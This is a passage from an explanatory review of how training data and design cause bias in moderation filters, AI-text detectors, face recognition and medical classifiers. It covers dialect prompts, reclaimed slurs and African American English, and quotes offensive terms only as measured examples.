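*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) describes an experiment closer to moderation, on the safety filters that block seemingly harmful text prompts to image generators. The researchers collected 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in standard American English, then had a language model, GPT-5.4, rewrite each one in African American English (AAE), Chicano English, Colloquial Singaporean English, Indian English and Jamaican English.

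They used these prompts to train a filter based on DistilBERT, a small language model. The training set always had about 4,150 prompts, so each dialect prompt replaced a standard one. They put all versions of a prompt in the same set, either training or test, so that the filter could not pass the test by remembering the standard version. The gap below is the average absolute difference between the false positive rates for a dialect and for standard English. The figure after ± is the standard deviation over ten runs.

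| Share of standard English | Dialect prompts (approximate) | Gap in false positive rate (points) | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 11.47 ± 7.35 | 68% |
| 99.5% | 21 | 5.24 ± 6.80 | 85% |
| 99% | 42 | 0.12 ± 0.25 | 99.5% |
| 97.5% | 104 | 0.19 ± 0.33 | 99.1% |
| 16.7% (equal shares) | 3,460 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 99.95% |

The filter trained only on standard English was still right 95% of the time on average. Almost all of its extra errors on dialects were false positives, and it caught harmful prompts equally well in every variety of English.

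Forty-two dialect prompts, or about eight per dialect, removed nearly the whole gap. With 21, the penalty appeared in some runs but not others, and in at least one run the gap must have exceeded 11 points. This fits the argument that a model needs a certain number of examples from a group, whatever percentage of the data they make up. With about four prompts per dialect, only some of them harmless, it is a matter of chance whether they include the features the filter needs to learn.

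The experiment shows that a dialect's absence from the training data can produce a penalty by itself, because only the mix of prompts changed. But a 1% share is unlikely to be enough in general, because the task was unusually easy. The harmful prompts came from a collection of risky requests and the harmless ones from captions of everyday photographs, and once the training data included a little dialect, the filter was right more than 99.9% of the time. Real moderation involves insults, jokes and quotations, which are much harder to tell apart than a bloody scene and a boy on a skateboard.

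The dialect was also machine-written, and GPT-5.4 may use the same few spellings repeatedly. If so, the filter would learn more from eight of these examples than from eight posts by real speakers. The researchers translated the prompts back into standard English with a different model and found that their meaning and harmfulness had barely changed. They acknowledge that this check cannot replace the judgement of native speakers and that the rewritten prompts may contain stereotypes.

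Another advantage was that each dialect prompt inherited its label from the standard original, so a harmless request was still labelled harmless whatever its spelling. The labels in a platform's training data come from annotators who see only the dialect version and may judge it more harshly.

### Filters that already exist

Kim and colleagues also ran their prompts through three existing filters, with less clear-cut results. An open-source filter called NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English, 43.8% in Chicano English and 32.4% in AAE. A prompt for a photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it scored 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in AAE, where the threshold for a flag is 0.5.

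NSFW-T did not penalise other dialects in the same way. Its false positive rate for Indian English was almost the same as for standard English. Its rate for Jamaican English was only about 8%, half the rate for standard English, even though Jamaican English is surely scarcer in its training data. Scarcity alone therefore does not determine whether a filter flags too much or too little. An unfamiliar spelling may resemble something in the harmful examples, or it may hide a word that the filter would otherwise have flagged.

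The second filter, LatentGuard, mostly reacted more strongly to harmful prompts in dialect. It caught 37% of those in standard English and 52% in AAE. OpenAI's Moderation API, which scores text for several kinds of harm, instead missed more harmful prompts in dialect. Its detection rate fell from 30% in standard English to 27% in AAE and 25% in Jamaican English, though it hardly ever flagged a harmless prompt in any variety. In a smaller test with other languages, its detection rate was nearly 8 points lower for Bavarian than for standard German, and 2.5 points lower for Egyptian Arabic than for Modern Standard Arabic.

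NSFW-T was reacting to particular features of Chicano English, not to odd-looking text in general. To test this, the researchers added random typing errors to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, as measured by a separate language model. The errors changed the filter's false positive rate by less than half a point, while Chicano English had raised it by 28 points.

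The control produced a different result for LatentGuard. Typing errors raised its false positive rate by 2.5 to 5.2 points, depending on how many the researchers added. AAE raised the rate by 4.3 points and the matching typing errors raised it by 3.1, so unfamiliar text in general could account for most of the increase from AAE.

The control also has a weakness, because a typing error damages an existing word, while a dialect version may also add new ones. One rewritten prompt described a skateboarder's jump as a "sick" trick, and its score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. Part of the increase may come from GPT-5.4's choice of slang, which a real speaker might not have used.

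Kim and colleagues attribute the dialect penalty to a lack of dialect in the training data. Their training experiment supports this for the filter they built. They did not vary the training data of the three existing filters, whose errors differ in kind and direction, so the explanation remains a hypothesis for those.

### Chest X-rays

The strongest evidence that a group can be harmed when its share of the training data is small but not zero comes from medicine. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained models to recognise 14 chest diseases in X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They set the share of women's images at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Every training set had 48,568 images, and the men's and women's sets contained the same number of cases of each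 disease, so neither the amount of data nor the base rate could explain the results.

Models trained only on men did worse on women, and vice versa. Even a group that supplied 25% of the 48,568 training images, or about 12,000, had a significantly lower AUC, averaged over all the diseases, than it had with a balanced training set. Balancing the data did not appear to hurt performance for either sex, because a balanced model did about as well on each sex as a model trained on that sex alone. The same tendency appeared with two other types of model and in a second collection of X-rays.

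Ceccon and colleagues used the same NIH collection for their chest disease test, and the two studies agree on the direction of the effect despite their apparent contradiction. Removing the women raised the gap from 0.01 to 0.06, one of only two significant increases Ceccon and colleagues found. The studies differ partly on what counts as a large effect. With 20 repetitions and thousands of test images, even a small drop in AUC can be statistically significant, but five extra missed diagnoses per hundred sick women is not trivial for a hospital.

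The designs also differ, since Larrazabal and colleagues replaced the missing women with men, while Ceccon and colleagues let the dataset shrink. Ceccon and colleagues also kept only one image per patient, citing earlier research in which this reduced bias. AUC measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, whereas the equal-opportunity gap depends on the threshold, so one can change without the other.

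Alloula and colleagues found almost no effect in a third collection of X-rays. As they raised a sex's share of the training data from 0% to 100%, the model's accuracy for that sex at detecting fluid around the lungs rose by only about 0.4 percentage points. In their main experiments, however, the models first trained on a random sample of patients of both sexes, and the researchers changed the shares only in a second stage of training. A model with "0% women" had therefore already seen many women's X-rays. This setup resembles a platform adapting an existing model, but it provides weaker evidence about a model that has never seen a group.

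### Face recognition

Deployed systems also provide evidence, but researchers outside the company that built a system usually cannot vary its training data. They have to infer causes from the pattern of errors.

*Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known study, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that commercial programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph made the most errors on darker-skinned women. Companies responded by collecting more data for the groups with high error rates. According to Rolf and colleagues, those groups' errors fell and overall accuracy often rose too. This fits the usual explanation that underrepresentation causes the errors, but companies under public pressure to fix a product may change more than its training data.

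*Gender Shades* studied systems that guess a person's sex, which is a different task from face recognition, although people often cite it as a study of face recognition. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) point this out in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, their test of face recognition for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A recognition system scores the similarity of two photographs and counts them as a match, meaning the same person, if the score passes a threshold. A false positive is a match between two different people.

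The NIST team tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. False positive rates often differed tenfold between groups, and sometimes more than a hundredfold. In photographs from immigration benefit applications, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Here too, a single threshold produces more errors for a group whose scores tend to be higher.

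A developer's location gives some indication of which faces its algorithm will misidentify. Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, whereas these rates are usually high. An earlier NIST report found that a Western algorithm and an East Asian one were each more accurate on faces from their own region at the strict thresholds that security applications use. In a more general test, both were more accurate on white faces, which were the majority in the training and test database.

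Developers in China probably train on more East Asian faces than developers elsewhere do, so these results fit the usual explanation, but they do not establish it. The pattern reversed for only some Chinese algorithms, and the NIST team did not retrain any of them with a different mix of faces. A developer's location also cannot explain why women had more false positives than men across algorithms and datasets. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a results page with tables from March 2025, lists underrepresentation in the training images as one possible cause of unequal false positives, but says that false positives arise mainly because some faces are anatomically similar.

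Misses, where the system fails to match two photographs of the same person, have a clearer cause outside the training data. Miss rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, and which group was disadvantaged depended on the photographs. In US police mugshots, which are taken under standard conditions, Black and white people had the lowest miss rates. In lower-quality pictures from border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher miss rates. The algorithms' training data were the same in both cases, and NIST attributes the difference to image quality. Poor lighting, for example, can leave a dark-skinned face underexposed. A better camera would address the problem directly, though more training examples might also help an algorithm handle bad pictures.

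The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States caused by false matches by March 2026. It also reports that regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition, which its stores had used to look for shoplifters. The regulators noted that false positives were more common in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

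### AI-text detectors

AI-text detectors classify text as written by a person or by a language model. When a detector mistakes a student's own essay for AI writing, the student can be accused of cheating. In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on human-written essays, some from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and others by American eighth-graders. The detectors wrongly attributed more than half of the TOEFL essays to AI but made almost no errors on the eighth-graders' essays, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which reproduces the study. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) notes that nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays were flagged by at least one detector.

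The likely reason is that many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so ordinary phrases score low. The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had much lower perplexity than the rest. When Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the detectors flagged far fewer of them, even though AI had now edited the text. False positives rose when ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays.

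Simple, predictable wording may suggest AI when the alternative is a fluent native speaker, but it is normal for someone writing in a second language. A detector can mistake second-language writing for AI text even without a shortage of such writing in its training data. A detector that only compares perplexity with a fixed threshold would make this mistake however many essays by non-native writers its developers had read, unless those essays led them to move the threshold or add other features.

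The comparison between the two sets of essays is flawed because the writers differed in age and topic as well as first language. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this problem by comparing two versions of the same document. They obtained 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers from an academic editing service, each with a version revised by a native-speaking editor. To measure false positive rates, they used texts from 2018 to 2022 and treated them all as human-written, because language models were not yet in wide use.

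The 13 detectors in the study gave very different results. Binoculars flagged almost none of the original manuscripts as AI-written, while another detector flagged all of them. The effect of editing the manuscripts also varied. It lowered the false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% for MAGE, a classifier trained on examples of human and AI writing, but raised it from 25.2% to 31.6% for Fast-DetectGPT, which relies on a language model's predictions. This suggests that non-native wording is not always what triggers a false positive.

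Park and colleagues had no comparable manuscripts by native speakers, so they could not measure a gap between the two groups. A detector that flags every manuscript may treat both groups equally badly. One of the three researchers also works for the company that supplied the texts. Even so, the study casts doubt on the idea that all detectors share a single bias.

Text length may matter too. Turnitin, which sells a detector, responded to the 2023 findings by reporting that its false positive rates differed significantly between native and non-native writers only for texts shorter than 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) recounts this and raises a similar concern about autistic writers, for whom the evidence has so far been anecdotal. These tests show that detectors can penalise an unusual style, but none of them retrained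 a detector with more essays from the affected group, so they don't measure how much of the penalty better training data would remove.

### When a small share does harm

Several of the largest effects come from a group being almost absent from the training data. In the experiments on women's incomes and dialect prompts, there was hardly any harm when the group made up 9% or 1% of the training data, but harm rose sharply when the group was removed entirely. Rolf and colleagues varied the mix of groups in five datasets and saw something similar in two. The overall error rose steeply for pictures of animals and vehicles once animals fell below 10% of the training set, and for skin images once older patients fell below 20%. The mix had much less influence on the overall error in the other three datasets. Alloula and colleagues found that a change in a group's share had on average about twice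 as much effect near 0% or 100% as it did over the whole range.

How small a share is too small depends on the task. In Alloula and colleagues' tests, groups were more sensitive to the mix of groups in the data when the model's representations of them differed more, in line with their proof. Three more familiar explanations did not consistently predict this sensitivity: how rare the group was in the earlier training data, how poorly the model had performed on it, and how unevenly its examples were split between the two labels.

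The researchers divided their dataset of toxic and harmless comments by whether a comment mentions a particular identity, not by who wrote it. They then raised a group's share of the second-stage training data from 0% to 100%. Accuracy rose by about nine percentage points for the split by sexual orientation, four for race, three for religion and two for gender, compared with less than one for a random split. When the researchers retrained only the model's last layer, accuracy changed by no more than half a point for any split. A developer who adapts a large model this way may therefore gain little from a better mix of examples.

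The results on these comments do not show which explanation is right, because the groups most sensitive to the mix of training data also have the highest rates of toxic comments. About 26% of the comments that mention sexual orientation or race are toxic, compared with 13% to 15% for religion and gender. In this dataset, unlike the others, the balance of labels predicted sensitivity very well.

Whether extra examples help depends on how accurately they are labelled. Adding 42 dialect prompts could repair a filter because all of them were labelled correctly. In the income data, adding records for thousands of women did not narrow the gap when a fifth of the high earners among them were mislabelled. If a platform found that its classifier penalised a dialect, and the training data already contained many posts in that dialect, checking a few hundred existing labels would be a better first step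 than collecting more posts.

All of these experiments changed a group's harmful and harmless examples together, so they do not test what happens when a group has many examples but few harmless ones. About 3% of the comments in Alloula's data mention sexual orientation, and those comments are more than twice as likely to be toxic as the rest. A model trained on this data could learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity.

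## Identity words and reclaimed slurs

A group can appear in thousands of training examples and still be scarce among the harmless ones. An early toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, had this problem and gave high scores to statements such as "I am a gay man". Jigsaw's slides on Data Council's website list similar errors. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82 out of 1, and a one-line definition of a Muslim scored 0.46.

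### How a name becomes evidence of abuse

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the errors to the training data, which consisted of 127,820 comments from the Wikipedia pages where editors discuss articles. Annotators marked a comment as toxic if its rudeness was likely to drive people out of the discussion. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In the test data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same was true of the training data, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (3% × 9.6% ÷ 0.5%). The last column of the table applies this calculation to other words.

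| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Toxic share of comments with the word (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

This could happen even if every label were correct. The classifier was a neural network that could take context into account, so in principle it could have learned to distinguish an insult from a self-description. But by the same arithmetic, only about 270 harmless training comments contained "gay". Misjudging all of them would have lowered the classifier's accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points, so training put little pressure on it to learn the difference. Toxic comments also tend to be short, so "I am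 a gay man" resembled them in length as well as vocabulary.

To measure the effect, Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates and inserted about 50 identity words into each. Some templates are harmless with any of the words, such as "I am a [word] person, ask me anything", and others are always toxic, such as "I hate all [word]". The templates produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every word appears in the same sentences, so differences in error rates between words must come from the words themselves.

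The researchers then retrained the classifier with 4,620 extra passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen because they contained the identity words most in need of harmless examples. They added enough passages for each word to lower the share of its examples that were toxic to the average, balancing short and long comments separately. They did not need to label the passages because encyclopedia articles are rarely abusive, and 99.5% of the 1,000 they checked were harmless. They trained a control version with 4,620 random passages instead.

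The targeted passages reduced the variation in false positive rates between identity words by 29%, while the random ones increased it by 5%. The improvement therefore came from harmless uses of particular words, not from more data. The AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed, from 0.960 to 0.959. Unlike in the experiments on group shares, the researchers added only harmless examples, which shrank the penalty but did not remove it.

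Dixon and colleagues measured errors on comments about a group, whoever wrote them. A straight journalist covering the film festival would face the same penalty as a gay visitor. Members of a group probably mention it more often than others do, so they are likely to be penalised more often.

### Comparing scores across groups

Counting false positives requires a threshold, and a different threshold can give a different picture. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore use the AUC, the probability that a random harmful comment scores higher than a random harmless one. Suppose a classifier gives eight comments these scores:

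| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that mention the group | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.95 |
| All other comments (the background) | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.8 |

Borkan and colleagues calculate three AUCs from different parts of such a table:

- **Subgroup AUC** uses only comments that mention the group. Both harmful ones score higher than both harmless ones, so it is 1.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) compares the background's harmful comments with the group's harmless ones. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, but the harmless 0.7 outranks the harmful 0.6, so the result is 0.75. A low value warns of false positives for the group.
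- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares the background's harmless comments with the group's harmful ones. All four pairs are in the right order, so it is 1. A low value would warn of missed abuse.

Within each row, the classifier scores harmful comments above harmless ones, but no single threshold works for both rows. A threshold low enough to flag the harmful background comment at 0.6 also flags the group's harmless comment at 0.7.

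Perspective's first toxicity model had this fault. On the template sentences, its subgroup AUC for "homosexual" was 0.98, but its BPSN AUC was 0.43. The model therefore gave a harmless sentence with the word a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence without it more than half the time. In a later version, trained with added harmless examples as Dixon and colleagues had proposed, the BPSN AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual", from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay" and from 0.67 to 0.98 for "lesbian".

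Despite these gains, a large difference in scores remained between harmless sentences containing "gay" and other harmless sentences. Another of the paper's measures implies that those containing "gay" scored higher about 98% of the time in the first version and 97% in the later one. Most of them no longer scored higher than toxic sentences, but a platform with a low threshold could still flag them.

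Real comments were a harder test than template sentences. Borkan and colleagues released 1.8 million comments from online forums, labelled for toxicity, and annotators recorded the identities mentioned in 450,000 of them. About 28% of the comments that mentioned gay people were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. The later version of Perspective did better on short comments, where its developers had added the most examples, but hardly better across comments of all lengths. Scores for short comments about Black and Asian people did not improve. The developers had added no harmless examples for those groups, so adding examples seems to help only with the groups and comment lengths they cover.

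### Mock insults and whole accounts

Encyclopedia articles can supply harmless sentences about gay people, but not the affectionate insults that some gay people trade. Linguists call these insults "mock impoliteness", and research on queer communities describes them as a way of coping with hostility. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, argue that automated tools that ignore this function may silence LGBTQ people. They used Perspective to score tweets by prominent drag queens in the United States. According to a summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), a significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

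The comparison cannot show how many harmless tweets a platform would have removed, because an account's overall score combines many tweets, while platforms usually flag posts one at a time. Suppose every tweet by a drag queen scores 0.3, while four out of five of a white nationalist's tweets score 0.1 and the rest score 0.85. The drag queen has the higher average, 0.3 against 0.25, but a platform that flags tweets scoring above 0.7 would flag none of hers and a fifth of his.

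The drag queens and white nationalists also differ in what they post. A white nationalist can call for mass expulsions in polite language, and a low score for *rudeness* would then be correct. This is a good reason not to use toxicity scores to measure hatred, but it does not prove that the drag queens' scores were wrong. Some of their tweets may have been abusive, so counting false positives requires judging each tweet separately.

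### Paired tests for slurs

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) avoids these problems by using short English texts written to have clear right answers. The researchers interviewed 21 staff members at 16 organisations that deal with online hate, then designed 29 tests, 18 with hateful texts and 11 with harmless ones that look similar. For example, "I love immigrants" is the harmless counterpart of "I hate immigrants". Five annotators judged each text, and the researchers kept the 3,728 on which at least four agreed with the intended answer. A later version covers ten other languages.

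The tests for slurs contrast different uses of the same word. Sabadin and colleagues quote the hateful "That's only natural for a queer like you" and the harmless "We fought hard for queer rights".

In December 2020 and January 2021, Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective, the commercial service SiftNinja, and two classifiers built on the language model BERT. The BERT classifiers had the same design but were trained on different sets of tweets, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000. The table shows how often each system correctly accepted harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. The n-word is a slur for Black people, the f-word here is a slur for gay men, and the b-word is an insult for women.

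| Slur | Texts | BERT (25,000 tweets) | BERT (100,000 tweets) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-word | 19 | 89.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F-word, short form | 16 | 0% | 6.2% | 0% | 0% |
| F-word, long form | 16 | 0% | 6.2% | 0% | 0% |
| "Queer" | 15 | 0% | 73.3% | 80% | 0% |
| B-word | 15 | 100% | 93.3% | 73.3% | 100% |
| **All** | **81** | **39.5%** | **33.3%** | **28.4%** | **18.5%** |

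Most of the results show a system flagging nearly all of the texts or nearly none, which suggests that the systems' decisions depended mostly on which word appeared, not on how the writer used it. All four flagged the harmless uses at least as often as hateful uses of slurs. SiftNinja, for instance, flagged 81.5% of the harmless texts and 50% of the hateful ones. The comparison is imperfect because the hateful texts also include slurs for other groups, some of which the systems may not have recognised.

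The two BERT classifiers shared a design but gave opposite results for the n-word, so training data must explain at least part of the pattern. The one trained on four times as many tweets flagged every harmless use, so a larger dataset did not prevent the error. Röttger and colleagues warn that their test gives only indirect evidence of causes, because poor results can come from gaps in the training data or from a model's inability to capture the relevant features of language.

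By comparison, the four systems correctly accepted between 98% and 100% of harmless swearing, such as "Fucking hell, what a day". Sabadin and colleagues suggest that classifiers have learned from many examples of harmless swearing but few of slurs used in solidarity. This explanation fits Dixon's results, though nobody outside the companies could check the commercial systems' training data.

HateCheck also shows that Perspective still had trouble with identity words after its developers had added harmless examples to its training data. At a threshold of 0.5, its score for attacks on identity flagged 46% of positive statements such as "[Group] are great" and 84% of texts that quoted hate speech to condemn it. People responding to abuse aimed at them could easily quote it in this way.

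### Reclaimed slurs and language models

Language models process context far better than the classifiers of 2020 did, so one might expect them to handle reclaimed slurs better. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight systems based on language models, with Perspective for comparison. Four were built for moderation: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. The other four were the general models GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat.

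The test used 300 English posts, 100 for each of the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. The posts come from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) by Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, who recruited annotators through networks for Black people, queer people and women in AI. At least five annotators from the relevant community judged each post. They were asked to assume that the writer belonged to the community, then decide whether the slur expressed pride, camaraderie or neither. Chance and Chang counted pride and camaraderie as "reclaimed" and "neither" as "derogatory", and took the majority answer as correct. By that standard, about 59% of the posts were reclaimed.

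Chance and Chang measured the systems' agreement with the annotators using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For all three slurs together, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where nearly every score was negative and the highest, Llama 3's, was 0.04. Labelling every post as reclaimed would have been correct 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better than that, after Chance and Chang added definitions to the systems' instructions.

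WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs and nearly every derogatory use. Its developers designed it mainly to judge people's requests to chatbots, not social media posts, so the result is weak evidence of how well it does that job. But if a platform used it to moderate posts, it could flag people for using reclaimed slurs.

LlamaGuard 3's written policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people because of their personal characteristics. Under this definition, an affectionate use of a slur within a group should pass, but the model flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates. It nearly always classed the flagged posts as hate, whether the annotators considered them reclaimed or derogatory. Omni-Moderation often gave reclaimed uses high scores for hate or harassment, but gave many derogatory posts with the b-word hate scores close to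 zero.

Chance and Chang found that general models did not consistently outperform models trained for moderation. They had expected them to, because they thought moderation training would make a model less sensitive to context. ShieldGemma outperformed Gemma 2, the general model it is based on; GPT-4o did slightly better than Omni-Moderation; and Llama 3 and LlamaGuard 3 were almost level. For users who post reclaimed slurs, the platform's choice of supplier may matter more than whether it chooses a specialised model.

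The low agreement scores are partly due to the labels. When Chance, Pattichis and colleagues asked annotators whether a slur was reclaimed, the annotators' agreement with one another was only 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word, where 0 again means chance. When annotators agree no more than chance would predict, their majority vote is an unreliable standard, and even an excellent classifier could score near zero against it. This could explain some of the poor results for the n-word, but not why Perspective gave every post containing that word a score of at least 0.40 for attacks on identity, while some posts containing the other two slurs scored lower.

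### Why definitions raised some scores

Chance and Chang also tested whether clearer instructions would help. For the models that could follow a prompt, they added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. For ShieldGemma, they stated in its policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard did not allow such changes.

The results are F1 scores, which are high when a system identifies most of the reclaimed uses and most of the posts it labels as reclaimed really are. The scores rose by between 0.11 and 0.27 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat.

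ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, mainly because it became more lenient. The new sentence lowered its estimated probability of a violation by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the reductions were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. For the b-word, the reduction was larger for derogatory uses (0.05) than for reclaimed ones (0.02).

A system can raise its F1 this much without telling the two uses apart. One that flags 64% of posts at random accepts 36% of the reclaimed uses, and 59% of the posts it accepts are reclaimed because 59% of all the posts are. Its F1 is 0.45. If it flagged only 30% at random, its F1 would rise to 0.64, and if it flagged nothing, to 0.74. ShieldGemma was not guessing at random, but the example shows why a higher F1 on this collection is weak evidence that a model distinguishes the two uses better. The added leniency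 also makes the model more likely to miss real abuse.

Only the longer prompt told the models to assume, as the annotators had, that the writer belonged to the group. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this shared assumption rather than from the definitions.

The models' written explanations changed more clearly than their decisions. When the prompt included the definitions, words such as "identity" and "camaraderie" became common in explanations of reclaimed uses for all three slurs, replacing more specific remarks about tone or emojis. The word "reclamatory", which came from the longer prompt, became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of why a use was *derogatory*. The models repeated the definitions' vocabulary but did not reliably use the definitions to separate reclaimed from derogatory uses. Separating them is difficult partly because a definition cannot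 supply missing facts, such as who wrote a post and for whom.

Chance and Chang say they cannot establish why the systems did worst on the slur reclaimed in Black communities. They list training data, annotation practices and differences in how reclaimed language appears online as possible causes. They note that the b-word, on which the systems did best, is widely used outside the group it targets, so harmless examples may be easier to find. Scarcity of harmless examples is therefore a plausible explanation, but they did not retrain any model to test it. Most of the systems date from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger models.

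### Audits of commercial services

*Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024) tested moderation services that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI sell to other platforms, using four collections of harmful and harmless texts. Its preliminary results indicate that all four services flagged too much speech about people of colour and LGBTQ+ people. Most also failed to reliably detect hate against disabled, Asian or Latino people.

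Hartmann and colleagues also replaced the name of a majority group with that of a minority in thousands of sentences and compared the scores. Most minority group names raised the score, usually only slightly. The effect was strongest for LGBTQ+ terms, appearing in every service and both sets of sentences. Earlier bias against mentions of women seemed to have largely disappeared. The researchers suggest that the training data contain too many toxic examples about the affected groups, but they had access only to the services' outputs.

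*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) compared Perspective with moderation services from OpenAI, Google and Clarifai on real comments that mention a single identity. All four had larger gaps for sexual orientation than for gender, ethnicity or disability, and OpenAI's was the largest. However, the main measure was the difference between groups in the share of comments flagged, whether or not the comments were harmful. In the audit's data, which came from Borkan and colleagues, 28% of comments mentioning gay people were toxic, compared with 23% of those mentioning heterosexual people. Even a perfect classifier would therefore flag comments about the two groups at different rates.

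Achara and Chhabra found that Google's service treated groups most equally, which is compatible with Hartmann and colleagues' finding that it wrongly flagged between 39% and 78% of harmless texts, depending on the collection. Achara and Chhabra also found that Google's service marked a larger proportion of comments as unsafe than the others did. When a service flags most comments about every group, its flagging rates have little room to differ.

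## African American English

A classifier can penalise people for how they write even when they mention no group. The best-studied case is African American English (AAE), which has its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. Millions of people in the United States speak it, including some who are not Black, and many Black Americans speak it only in some settings or not at all.

Outsiders tend to mistake the grammar of African American English (AAE) for errors and its idioms for insults. "I be at the office by 7:30" means the speaker is usually there by then. "I been knowing that" means the speaker has known it for a long time. "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday". In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) ran those last two sentences through Perspective, which gave the AAE version a toxicity score of 95% and the other 6%. A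 greeting that used the n-word with an "-a" ending scored 90%, while "What's up, bro!" scored 7%. Among Black speakers, that form of the word is usually harmless, whereas the form ending in "-er" is generally a racist slur.

### Guessing a dialect from places and words

Twitter accounts rarely state the user's race, and nobody has sorted millions of tweets by dialect. Most research therefore relies on a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor introduced in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). They took 59.2 million tweets with map coordinates, posted by 2.8 million users in the United States in 2013. For each tweet they looked up the racial make-up of the surrounding census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people, and averaged the results for each user.

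The model then learned four vocabularies, one each for Black, white, Hispanic and Asian neighbourhoods, by assigning every word of every tweet to one of them. Each assignment depends on how common the word already is in that vocabulary, the other words in the tweet, and the user's neighbourhoods, which count for as much as ten extra words. A tweet's AAE score is roughly the share of its words assigned to the vocabulary for Black neighbourhoods.

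Blodgett and colleagues checked the result against what linguists know about AAE. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", 30 were more typical of the Black-neighbourhood vocabulary than of the others. Three grammatical constructions, including the habitual "be", were 9 to 14 times as common in tweets by users with high scores as in tweets by users of white-aligned English (the vocabulary of white neighbourhoods).

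The scores are still rough. The average tweet has nine or ten words, so the user's neighbourhood can affect the score as much as the text does. A tweet containing only words that everyone uses, from a user in an area that is 85% Black, would score about 0.85, and researchers often count anything above 0.8 as AAE. The AAE grammar was also most frequent in tweets scoring between 0.7 and 0.8, possibly because the highest-scoring tweets are short. A strict cut-off may therefore favour brief tweets with distinctive words over tweets with AAE grammar.

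Location is a poor guide to race, too. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar (2018) point out in *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text* that census figures go out of date, people tweet away from home, and users who share their location are unusual. They instead paid survey participants to state their race and share their Twitter accounts. Classifiers trained on Blodgett's data identified the Black participants with an AUC of 0.73 or 0.80, depending on the method, compared with 0.87 for the best text classifier trained on the survey.

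### From labels to false positives

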